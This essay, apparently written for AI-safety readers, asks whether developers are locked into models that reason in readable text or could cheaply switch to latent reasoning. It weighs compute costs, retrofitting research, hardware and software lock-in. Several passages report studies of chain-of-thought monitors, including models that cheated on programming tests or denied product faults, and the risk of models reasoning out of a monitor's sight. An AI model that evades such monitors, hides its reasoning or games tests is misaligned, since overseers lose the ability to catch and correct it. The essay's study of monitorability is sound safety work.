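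OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6 percent of this went to final training runs, the ones that produced released models. Its estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their accounts before listing on the stock exchange, are 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. All three estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and would be about 12 percent without that model.

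Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on this kind of computing in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports. If final runs took a tenth to a quarter of the $4.1 billion, they cost $0.4 billion to $1 billion, or 4 to 11 percent of total expenses.

The share may since have fallen. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In 2026, computing budgets grew much faster than the cost of training runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its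 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

A $500 million run would be 1 percent of OpenAI's 2026 commitment. This comparison makes retraining look a little more affordable than it is, because the commitment also covers serving customers, and developers may not have disclosed enough about their largest recent runs for anyone to estimate their cost. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that the cost of final runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and projected runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Even at several times that price, a single run would be a small part of what the leading developers spend.

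OpenAI's move from chatbots to reasoning models is a real example of a paradigm change. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training behind o1, o3 and their smaller versions took between 1 and 30 percent as much computing as training the models they were built from. That range leaves out the research that came first. If it is roughly right, OpenAI changed the way its best models reason with less than a third of the computing it had used to train the original models.

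### How long a model lasts

AI companies aren't tied to old models for long. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, and replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT after about two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after 22 months.

AI developers replace their models far more often than operators replace reactors or aircraft. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. By late October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was describing users' disappointment with Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which makes at least five versions in about a year. An American reactor can run for 60 years, and an airliner typically flies for about 25.

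Developers often build several versions on one pretrained model, meaning one that has completed the long first stage of training on general text. They can change how they reward the model with each version, as OpenAI did when it introduced reasoning models. Changing the architecture is a bigger step, and developers would have fewer chances to do it if they had to repeat the pretraining each time.

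### Converting a trained model

Researchers have found ways to change a model's architecture without repeating pretraining. The one most relevant to readable reasoning adds recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before the model writes the next piece of text. Each extra pass lets the model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three small pretrained transformers, each with about a billion parameters, to use some of their layers repeatedly. From the 22 layers of one model, TinyLlama, they kept the first four, the last four and eight in between, and removed the other six. They then trained the model to pass its results through the middle eight layers repeatedly, four times on average during training.

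Removing layers damaged the model, so McLeish and colleagues first trained it on ordinary web text to repair it, then on a mixture that included mathematics. The two stages used 52 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which is 1.7 percent of the 3 trillion used in TinyLlama's original training. The conversion took about 3 percent as much computing as the original training, a higher share because the converted model repeats layers.

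They gave an unconverted TinyLlama the same further training for comparison. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Unconverted | Converted, 1 pass | Converted, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.2 | 26.5 | 51.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.4 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.5 | 31.6 | 37.7 |

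With 32 passes, the converted model lost nothing on these tests and gained six points in school mathematics. Without the repair stage, its scores fell to 32.7 on ARC-Challenge and 39.4 on MMLU, both below those of an unconverted model with the same training. In a separate experiment with a different small model, McLeish and colleagues estimated that a recurrent model trained from scratch would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with a converted one.

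To achieve these gains, a converted model runs each token through 264 layers (32 passes through eight layers, plus eight more in total at the two ends), compared with TinyLlama's 22. This twelvefold increase in computing recurs every time a customer asks a question, so its cost belongs in g, as a deduction from the yearly advantage. The converted models can still be good value for difficult problems, because extra passes raise their accuracy, whereas more training had stopped helping the originals.

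Another method, distillation, trains a new model to imitate an old one and can carry a transformer's abilities into a different architecture. In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Bick and colleagues distilled Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a version of Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. They used 3 billion tokens, about 2 percent of what Phi-1.5 was trained on. Average accuracy on six standard tests fell by a little over two percentage points.

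So a change of architecture can require only a few percent of the original training and lose little or nothing, at least at this size. The same may not hold for frontier models, which are at least hundreds of times larger, and McLeish and colleagues say larger experiments are needed. They also excluded training text produced by reasoning models, so they didn't test whether a model that already reasons well in writing keeps that skill, or can learn to reason internally instead, when a developer adds recurrence.

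### What else a developer would have to redo

A developer changing paradigm would have to pay for more than the final training run, which accounted for only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. Through much of that work, OpenAI learned how to make its present method work. A developer switching to another method would have to learn many of those lessons again, partly through failed attempts.

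Having to repeat experiments can reverse the result in the table. If making a new method work means repeating a third of OpenAI's 2024 experiments, C rises by $1.5 billion, from $0.3 billion to $1.8 billion. A method worth $1 billion for one year would then no longer be worth adopting.

But the leading developers now earn enough for modest improvements to be worth a lot. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. A paradigm that improved Anthropic's finances by 3 percent of revenue for one year would cover the $1.8 billion, and a gain of that size is an ordinary product improvement. If the cost of proving a new method had grown as fast as OpenAI's computing budget, which has risen roughly sevenfold since 2024, the necessary gain would be closer to a fifth of revenue, which would be a major advance. Which estimate is closer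 depends on whether ideas can be tested on small models, and developers don't publish that.

A company that goes second spends less because, as Denain and Wu point out, it can learn what works at the frontier and skip much of the exploration. They therefore expected lagging companies to devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs. MiniMax did so but Z.ai didn't, so the data from three companies isn't enough to show how large the saving is.

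The rest of the bill depends on what exactly the developer is changing:

- **Reinforcement-learning environments** are collections of tasks with automatic scoring, such as programming problems with tests. Most of them score only the final answer, so they can train a model that reasons internally as easily as one that reasons in text.
- **Evaluations** of ability are reusable for the same reason. Safety evaluations that read the chain of thought are not, and neither are the monitors that read it while a model is in use.
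- **Product integration** has to happen for every new model, whatever its paradigm. Business customers retest their software, and individual users can be attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and brought it back for paying subscribers within days because so many complained.

Customers' switching costs mostly tie them to a supplier, and Rolfes expects those costs to outlast any lead on benchmarks. These costs don't stop the supplier from changing paradigms, because it can put a different kind of model behind the same service, and customers may notice only that the answers are faster or better. With the Boeing 737, by contrast, pilots' training tied airlines to the design itself.

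A developer that abandoned readable reasoning would therefore lose mainly safety tools, which add to its switching cost only if it feels obliged to replace them. If it took monitoring seriously, it would need another way to monitor its models before releasing them, and that might be the largest switching cost. Otherwise, it would save money by switching.

### A moving target

Even a better training method starts at a disadvantage, because developers keep improving the existing one. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a rival method that would halve costs today is worth only a little more than three months of ordinary progress. If it needed a year's work first and gained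 none of that progress in the meantime, it would have to be thirteen times cheaper than today's method to match the existing one by the time it was ready.

That is the worst case for the rival. Cheaper chips and better training data help nearly any method. Some of the fall in costs also came from changes of method, so the fall partly reflects how often developers switch. Still, the current paradigm has a large advantage unrelated to the price of a training run. It benefits from the increasing returns that Arthur described, because developers put most of their effort into the method they already use, and that effort makes it better.

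The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a new paradigm could catch up quickly. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer in 2017 and the launch of ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so any leading developer willing to try a new idea could soon train it at full size. The post also argues that the leading developers won't take that risk while their present methods keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, they would go through a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had.

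I would put less weight on the few months, which is a guess, than on the order of events. 

On this account, developers keep a paradigm because it still produces gains, and drop it quickly once it doesn't. A safer paradigm would then last as long as it kept improving, which gives some assurance that it would stay in use, though less than lock-in would.

### Whether a developer could come back

If leaving a paradigm is cheap, returning might be cheap too. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be wrong, and didn't expect better forecasting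 to solve the problem.

By that standard, AI's weak lock-in is an advantage, because a developer could reverse a change it regretted. Advocates of a safer paradigm also have reason to welcome this, since they might have picked the wrong paradigm.

But a developer has to notice a mistake before correcting it. A developer that abandons readable reasoning loses some of the evidence that would show the decision was wrong. Changing a reactor's coolant doesn't deprive its operators of evidence in this way.

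The economics also favor staying with the new method, even if switching costs the same in both directions. The developer in the table paid $0.3 billion for a method worth an extra $1 billion a year. To return to the old method, it would have to pay another $0.3 billion and give up the $1 billion a year. It will do so only if something outweighs that loss, such as a new law or an agreement under which its competitors go back too.

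The longer developers wait, the harder it becomes to return to readable reasoning. After the move, they put their effort into improving the new method, and readable reasoning falls behind, as its rivals did when it was the standard. At the rate Roodman measured, a paradigm that got no improvement for two years would be about 170 times more expensive for the same performance. The real gap would be much smaller, because some improvements to the new method would carry over to the old one. Products could also make a return harder. If models that reason internally answered faster, customers would build services that relied on the speed, and going back to long written reasoning would break them.

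Returning to an earlier training paradigm means using it to build a competitive new model. Old models are easy to keep, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Those models could be run again, but few customers would choose a two-year-old model over a current one.

How hard it is to return to an earlier design depends partly on how the developer moved away from it. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) added recurrence to a model with half a billion parameters, and designed the conversion so that a single pass would follow the original route through the layers. On a set of science questions, the converted model with one pass did no worse than the original, within a margin fixed in advance. In one version, Shapiro trained only 6 million added parameters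 and left the original ones unchanged, so removing the additions would restore the original model exactly. That version scored 83.8 percent on the task it was trained for, compared with 84.0 percent for a version with 180 million trained parameters.

TinyLlama's conversion was much less reversible. McLeish and colleagues had discarded six layers, and with a single pass their model scored 26.5 percent in school mathematics, compared with 45.2 percent for the unconverted model. A developer can evidently choose to keep a conversion reversible, but Shapiro's model was tiny and its task narrow. A developer that continued training a converted model for months would also have to keep checking that it still worked with a single pass.

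### Restoring readable reasoning by further training

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further training can restore monitorability, the degree to which overseers can tell what a model is doing. It started with models whose written reasoning had become less useful to a monitor.

The method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The training program compares an output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all of them. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2, or about 1.4, before an adjustment for length. If they are equal, the chain of thought predicts the output no better than average and the reward is zero. A second term penalises the model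 for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so that it can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code.

In the first experiment, an AI judge scored how complete and understandable the reasoning was. Further training recovered 56 percent of the average loss on difficult science questions, the subject used in training. It recovered 42 percent on a broad knowledge test and 24 percent on competition mathematics.

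The second experiment used a programming model that often cheated on its tests. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4 percent of the cheating before the extra training and 37 percent afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The model's cheating rate also fell from 86 to 27 percent. Without the penalty term, the monitor caught 55 percent of the cheating but wrongly flagged a fifth of the honest solutions.

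The best recovery came in a customer-service setting, where the model often denied known faults in a product. Denials fell from 56 to 25 percent of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93 percent of those that remained, up from 40 percent. According to the paper's abstract, most or all of the lost monitorability was recovered. That fits this experiment, where the monitor's overall accuracy returned to its original level, but overstates the recovery in the first experiment.

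The same training also improved monitoring of models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether a model would give an unsafe answer. The models' reasoning often grew longer, roughly doubling in one test of ethical judgements, which raises the cost of generating each answer.

These results are encouraging for a developer that has let its models' reasoning deteriorate, but much less informative about one that has moved to latent reasoning. Every model in the experiments still reasoned in text, so there was text to improve. A model that does its serial reasoning internally could write an informative account of its answer and still leave the important steps out of the text. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*,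 proved that reasoning must carry information about the output for monitoring to help, but that this alone isn't enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, cautions that monitorability may depend on standard transformers having to write out long reasoning. It advises developers to prefer architectures with this constraint, all else equal, until they have other, equally effective ways of seeing inside a model. It also advises them, where appropriate, not to train the chain of thought for any purpose except better outputs and actions. Anwar and colleagues' method does train it for another purpose. They defend this by arguing that the training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn which monitor to evade. They haven't yet shown that the method can repair losses from ordinary training, or that its benefit survives later training.

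*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a research proposal, aims to reduce the hidden reasoning directly by teaching a model to stop partway through its layers when the next piece of text is easy to predict. With less computation available internally, the model should have to write more of its reasoning down. If this worked on a model with recurrent depth, it might move some of the reasoning back into text, but the researchers were still looking for collaborators.

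A developer that wanted the option of returning to a paradigm could prepare before leaving it. It could require that a converted model still work with a single pass, as Shapiro's did, and keep improving a smaller model that reasons in text so that the skills and monitoring tools stayed current. This would cost money every year and earn nothing unless the developer went back. Spain took a similar precaution by using dual-gauge sleepers on its railways.

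## Whether AI's hardware, software and skills hold a paradigm in place

The second premise is that little of AI's installed hardware is useful for only one training paradigm. If so, a developer that gives up readable reasoning can keep its chips and data centres, much as the Southern railways kept their roadbeds when they changed gauge.

One objection is that the same chips may run some methods better than others, and so influence which methods developers choose. Another is that skills can hold a technology in place even when it involves hardly any expensive equipment, as the QWERTY keyboard suggests.

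### What AI chips compute

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. To multiply a row of numbers by a matrix, a chip takes the row's dot product with each column, which means multiplying the entries in pairs and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 0, 2) is 4 + 0 + 6 = 10.

One step in a model might turn a row of 4,096 numbers into another row of 4,096. That takes 4,096 dot products, which together involve about 17 million multiplications. The dot products don't depend on one another, so a chip with enough arithmetic circuits can compute thousands of them at once.

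Engineers gave graphics processors, or GPUs, many such circuits because drawing an image means doing the same calculation for many points. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. Nvidia has since added tensor cores to its GPUs, which multiply small blocks of matrices. Its H100 chip has 528 tensor cores, with about 270,000 multiply-and-add circuits in all, based on figures from the chip start-up Etched. Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, pass numbers through a large grid of similar circuits.

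These chips can run several very different kinds of model:

- A transformer uses dot products to compare each piece of text with earlier ones, a step called attention, and does most of its other work with large matrix multiplications.
- A diffusion language model starts with a text whose words are mostly hidden or scrambled and improves many positions at once over several passes. The network that does this is usually a transformer.
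- A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it needs the same operations as an ordinary transformer, only more of them.
- A state-space model, such as Mamba, keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each token.

The state-space model looks like a poor fit for a parallel chip, because each summary depends on the one before. But its update has a simple form. For a single number h in the summary,

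h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t),

where a(t) and b(t) depend on the token at position t and not on the summary. Two updates in a row give

h(2) = a(2)a(1) × h(0) + a(2)b(1) + b(2),

which is again a number times the old summary plus another number. The chip can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the merged pairs, and so on. It gets through 1,024 updates in about ten rounds.

A chip may be able to run a new kind of model but run it inefficiently. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey of AI chips, that tensor processors lose some of their energy advantage when a model's calculations don't have the shapes the designers assumed. More specialised chips may have to pass unsupported operations back to an ordinary processor, which wastes time and energy.

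### Three trillion dollars of mostly general equipment

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have not yet started, some of them lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven companies keep roughly $3 trillion in commitments off their balance sheets. The two counts overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

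Investments this large and long-lasting are hard to reverse, but most of the equipment isn't specific to one paradigm. A building with power and cooling can house any kind of AI chip, and GPUs and TPUs can run all four kinds of model. The total also includes some spending outside data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. A developer that moved from readable to latent reasoning could probably keep almost all of its equipment.

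A more radical change could make existing chips obsolete. For example, GPUs would be of little use in a paradigm that depended on neuromorphic processors, which imitate the brain's sparse and irregular signals. Even then, data center buildings and their power supplies would keep much of their value.

The spending could also make a safer paradigm harder to keep. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the industry's investment may never pay off. A company committed to decades of rent has a strong reason to use whichever method earns the most from each chip. If that method were latent reasoning, the data centres would increase the gain from switching while adding almost nothing to the cost.

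### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors did too few calculations at once to train large networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

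Hooker's argument is compatible with the premise that AI hardware is general. GPUs can run many kinds of model, but they run some much faster than others, and a researcher with a fixed budget will get better results from the fast ones. Hooker points to capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance falls sharply on GPUs and TPUs because they rely on operations other than matrix multiplication.

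In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two engineers at Google DeepMind, describe how this advantage can grow. Chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and chipmakers then design the next chips for them. Funding, talent and software also go to those algorithms. This is close to Arthur's model of increasing returns, with later adopters benefiting from earlier ones partly through better chips.

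They also consider the opposite view, that matrix-based methods won on merit because they improved most as developers added computing power. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody spent decades designing chips for the alternatives. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, attributes the transformer's spread from text to images and sound to GPU economics. One well-known image model cuts a picture into 196 square patches and treats them like a sequence of words, which Seol regards as convenience mistaken for a discovery about intelligence. But transformers have also performed very well on images when trained on enough data, so convenience is at most part of the explanation.

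### Whether slow training has protected readable reasoning

Parallel chips perform worst when each calculation needs the previous result. Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and updated an internal state. Unlike Mamba's, these updates could not be merged in pairs, because each new state was a more complicated function of the old one. Training on a text of 8,000 tokens therefore took at least 8,000 consecutive steps.

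A transformer avoids this during training because the whole text is already available, so it can process all 8,000 tokens together, one layer at a time. With 100 layers, that takes about 100 sequential steps, however long the text is.

Written reasoning suits this arrangement because once a model has written a chain of thought, every token is known and the training program can process them all together. If the model instead passed its final internal numbers from each token to the next, it would have to finish all 100 layers for one token before starting the next, so 8,000 tokens would take 800,000 sequential steps. A developer could keep its chips busy by processing many texts at once, but each training update would still have to wait for the whole chain.

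This has probably made some forms of latent reasoning less attractive, and so helped to keep reasoning readable. But it is a much weaker obstacle to recurrent depth, where the model repeats layers within each token and can still process all the tokens together. McLeish and colleagues' converted TinyLlama used four passes on average during training, so a typical token went through 40 layers, compared with 22 in the original model. Parallel chips can handle the extra layers easily.

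The obstacle is also smaller in reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. A reasoning model has to write its attempts one token at a time, so this stage already requires long sequential computation. Latent reasoning would still lose the fast parallel step that follows, in which the model learns from the finished attempts, but this loss matters less as the developer spends more of its budget on generating attempts.

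Parallel chips may have delayed latent reasoning, but nobody has measured by how much. A simpler explanation for why models reason in text is that they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and reasoning in text works.

Parallel chips do not generally help the safer option either. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that these chips encouraged researchers to adopt large neural networks, whose workings are hard to understand, over more transparent methods such as decision trees. A simple decision tree is a series of choices, each based on one measurement, that a person can follow from start to finish. Trees gain much less from GPUs than neural networks do.

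Hardware can't be the whole reason that trees lost, though. As Seet and colleagues acknowledge, trees cope badly with images and language, where no single measurement is very informative. They also think it would be naive to expect the industry to accept worse performance for interpretability alone, and hope to persuade it with lower energy use.

### Chips for one architecture or one model

The premise would become less true if developers moved to specialised chips. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Etched estimated that only 3.3 percent of an H100's transistors do matrix multiplication, and that dropping support for other designs would leave room for far more transistors that do. The 3.3 percent figure overstates the possible gain, because many of the other transistors store and move data, and a transformer chip needs those too. Etched accepted that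 its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced the transformer.

The financial argument for custom chips was reasonable. Etched put the cost of a custom chip project at $50–100 million, so a company spending $10 billion on running its models could justify one with a 1 percent efficiency gain. OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 is about five times that $10 billion.

Etched, which had bet everything on the transformer, has since changed course. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company moved to chips that support a variety of architectures. Etched (2026) said in a June press release that its systems were running Mamba as well as transformers, and in an August release that they already run "non-transformer designs". The trading firm Jane Street installed the first customer rack in July. Etched didn't explain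 the change in these announcements, but it evidently saw an advantage in supporting other architectures.

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has gone much further by building a single model's parameters into a chip's circuits. This avoids the delay and power use of fetching the parameters from memory (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*). The first Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, at 16,960 tokens a second. That is about 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). The chipmaker AMD announced in August that it would buy Taalas and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter.

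The owner of a Taalas chip can make small adjustments to the model, but any larger change requires a new chip. Meta released the model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024, so it was 19 months old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026.

Etched and Taalas both make chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Developers can still train new models on general chips, so a stock of specialised ones would make changing paradigms more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. Neither company's chips would necessarily keep models' reasoning readable. A chip that runs only transformers could probably run a looped transformer, since it uses the same layers, and Taalas could hardwire either a model that writes its reasoning down or one that reasons internally.

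Fast chips could help readable reasoning in a different way. At Taalas's speed, a model could write a 10,000-token chain of thought in about 0.6 seconds, compared with 28 seconds at one forty-eighth of that speed. Latent reasoning is commercially attractive partly because customers wouldn't have to wait for the model to write so much, but chips like these would make that wait much shorter. So far, Taalas has shown this speed only with a small model.

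The wider obstacle to specialised hardware is timing. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI+HW 2035* that AI methods change within months and hardware over years, so chipmakers end up optimising future chips for current models. Etched needed three years to deliver its first rack. As long as methods keep changing this fast, buyers have good reason to prefer flexible chips, which also make methods easier to change. If progress slowed and the leading models looked alike for years at a time, specialised chips would become a safer investment and hardware lock-in would grow.

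### What QWERTY shows about skills

In David's account, typists' skills kept QWERTY in place. Employers bought QWERTY machines because most trained typists used them, and new typists learned QWERTY because most employers had the machines. Hardly anyone changes their keyboard layout today, even though they can do it for free in their computer's settings.

Economists disagree about whether this was a loss. They usually compare QWERTY with the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. David cited wartime experiments by the US Navy, which found that faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In 1990 Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the Navy had measured the Dvorak and QWERTY groups differently, and that Dvorak was probably involved in the experiments. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government, in which typists practising four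 hours a day needed more than 25 days just to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's layout. Supporters of Dvorak's layout have accused the researcher who ran that study of bias too.

Later research on finger movements put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at roughly 2 to 6 percent. Suppose a typist spends 100 hours retraining and then types 5 percent faster. Recovering the lost time takes 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need eight years. On these figures, most people are right to stay with QWERTY, so its persistence is not a market failure.

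David's history is therefore weak evidence that markets choose bad technologies, but better evidence that skills can hold a technology in place, because the second claim doesn't depend on how good the rival is. Even a small effort to switch is enough to deter people if the gain is also small and each person has to make the effort alone.

### CUDA, frameworks and trained staff

The most obvious counterpart in AI is the software nearest to the chip. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Engineers use it to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention, very efficiently. Frameworks such as PyTorch let researchers describe a model in a few lines and call those kernels without writing their own. Other software, such as vLLM, serves finished models to customers.

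Much of this software favours the transformer. Etched pointed out in 2024 that every popular library for serving models had special kernels for transformers, and that some techniques for speeding them up were hard to use with other architectures.

A rival can lose for this reason even if it needs less arithmetic than a transformer. Suppose it needs 20 percent less, but its kernels keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy only 20 percent of the time, compared with Etched's figure of about 30 percent for transformers on GPUs. The rival then takes 0.8 × 30 / 20 = 1.2 times as long as the transformer. A researcher who compares the two may drop the rival, even though it would have taken 20 percent less time with equally good kernels.

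Good kernels take skilled engineers a long time to write, which is a serious obstacle for a university group. The largest AI companies already employ people to write their own kernels, and could have them write kernels for a promising rival paradigm. Software lock-in is therefore likely to affect the researchers who try out unusual ideas more than the frontier developers who decide whether to use those ideas at scale.

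CUDA itself mostly ties developers to Nvidia. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of 3,876 popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, for signs of the hardware used to train them. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models and no sign of any chip for more than 40 percent. Nvidia therefore accounts for at least two thirds of the models with any sign of a chip. The true share could be lower, because the method treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, and developers may mention it only to explain how to run a model.

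Developers can leave Nvidia when they have a reason to. Ríos and colleagues found public reports linking both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia chips and reportedly used a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4. A model can behave differently on another company's hardware, and one study that Ríos and colleagues cite found differences in accuracy of up to 9 percent. But these moves changed the supplier without changing how the models reason, and a developer could just as easily abandon readable reasoning while staying with Nvidia.

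The skills of AI staff transfer more easily than those of typists. Someone who knows how to prepare data, run thousands of chips together and find faults in a training run can use most of that knowledge with another paradigm. Coordination is also easier, because an AI company can tell its own staff to work on a new method and pay them while they learn, whereas typists and employers each had to guess what the other would do.

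Published results tie developers to the transformer more subtly. Researchers have years of data on how transformers improve with size, so a developer can predict fairly well how a larger one will perform. Developers have no such record for a new architecture, so training one is riskier. Etched argued that this risk grows with the price of training runs, because a company about to spend billions of dollars will want a design it understands. Benchmarks add little pressure to keep reasoning readable, since most score only the final answer.

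### How firmly the transformer itself is held

The transformer has been the leading architecture for language models for most of the time since 2017. Etched described the designs of GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 3, from 2024, as nearly identical apart from scale. The transformer has lasted a long time by AI standards, probably partly because of the accumulated software and experience.

The transformer's long life doesn't prove lock-in, because it may simply have been the best design available. There is also evidence that developers can move away from it gradually. Nvidia and others have released hybrid models in which state-space layers replace most of the attention layers. This works because a layer only has to accept and produce rows of numbers of the right length, whatever it does in between. A railway can't change its gauge one rail at a time, but a developer can replace some of a model's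 layers, retrain it and see whether it improves.

The transformer therefore seems moderately locked in, more than the low cost of retraining alone would suggest but much less than a railway gauge. For AI safety, the important question is whether any of this lock-in extends to readable reasoning.

### The transformer can stay while readable reasoning goes

AI has several layers of technology, and each can last while the one above it changes:

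| What might stay in place | What helps to hold it there | Would a move to latent reasoning disturb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel chips and data centres | Long leases, chip orders, years of chip design | No |
| CUDA and the main frameworks | Existing code, trained engineers | Very little |
| The transformer | Fast kernels, experience, records of how it scales | Not if the model uses recurrent depth |
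| Readable reasoning | Monitoring tools, safety evaluations, its usefulness to developers | Yes |

This resolves most of the conflict between the premise and the objections, because the hardware lottery and software lock-in mainly affect the first three rows, while the safety argument is about the last row.

Arthur's arithmetic shows why strong lock-in to the transformer may not keep developers using readable reasoning. Suppose the transformer's software, skills and published results are worth 30 units to any developer that uses it, and tools specific to readable reasoning are worth another 2. A looped transformer that reasons internally is better on its merits by 4 units and can use the same transformer software. The developer compares 30 + 2 = 32 for readable reasoning with 30 + 4 = 34 for the looped model, and switches. The 30 units don't affect the choice because both options have them.

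Suppose the rival isn't a transformer. It is also better by 4 units, but only 20 of the 30 units carry over, so it is worth 24 and the developer doesn't switch. The transformer's lock-in can therefore protect readable reasoning from rivals that need a new architecture, but not from those that keep the old one. Recurrent depth concerns advocates of readable reasoning because it keeps the transformer.

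The Boeing 737 is a precedent for this. Lock-in preserved its type certificate and its appeal to airlines with crews already trained on it, because keeping them saved money, but the aircraft's handling still changed.

Increasing returns work the same way in AI, because developers improve whatever makes their models more capable or cheaper to run. A safety property benefits only if it also helps with something developers would pay for anyway.

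Readable reasoning has such uses. An engineer can read it to find out why a model failed a task, or to notice that a faulty test is rewarding the wrong behaviour. A developer can also use one model's written reasoning to train another. The more developers depend on it for this work, the larger the 2 units in the example become. If they rose above 4, the developer would keep readable reasoning even without a rule requiring it.

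But these uses don't need all of the reasoning to be readable. A short written summary might be enough to find most faults in a product, even if the model did the rest of its thinking internally. An overseer would need the parts the summary left out to catch a model hiding its intentions, and developers have much less commercial reason to keep those parts readable.

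## Whether open publication and many developers undermine a shared choice

A developer might accept some lost sales to keep its models' reasoning readable if it expected its competitors to do the same. According to the third and fourth premises, it can't expect this, because researchers publish rival methods for anyone to use and because so many developers can train capable models that one of them is bound to abandon the practice.

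### How recurrent depth spread

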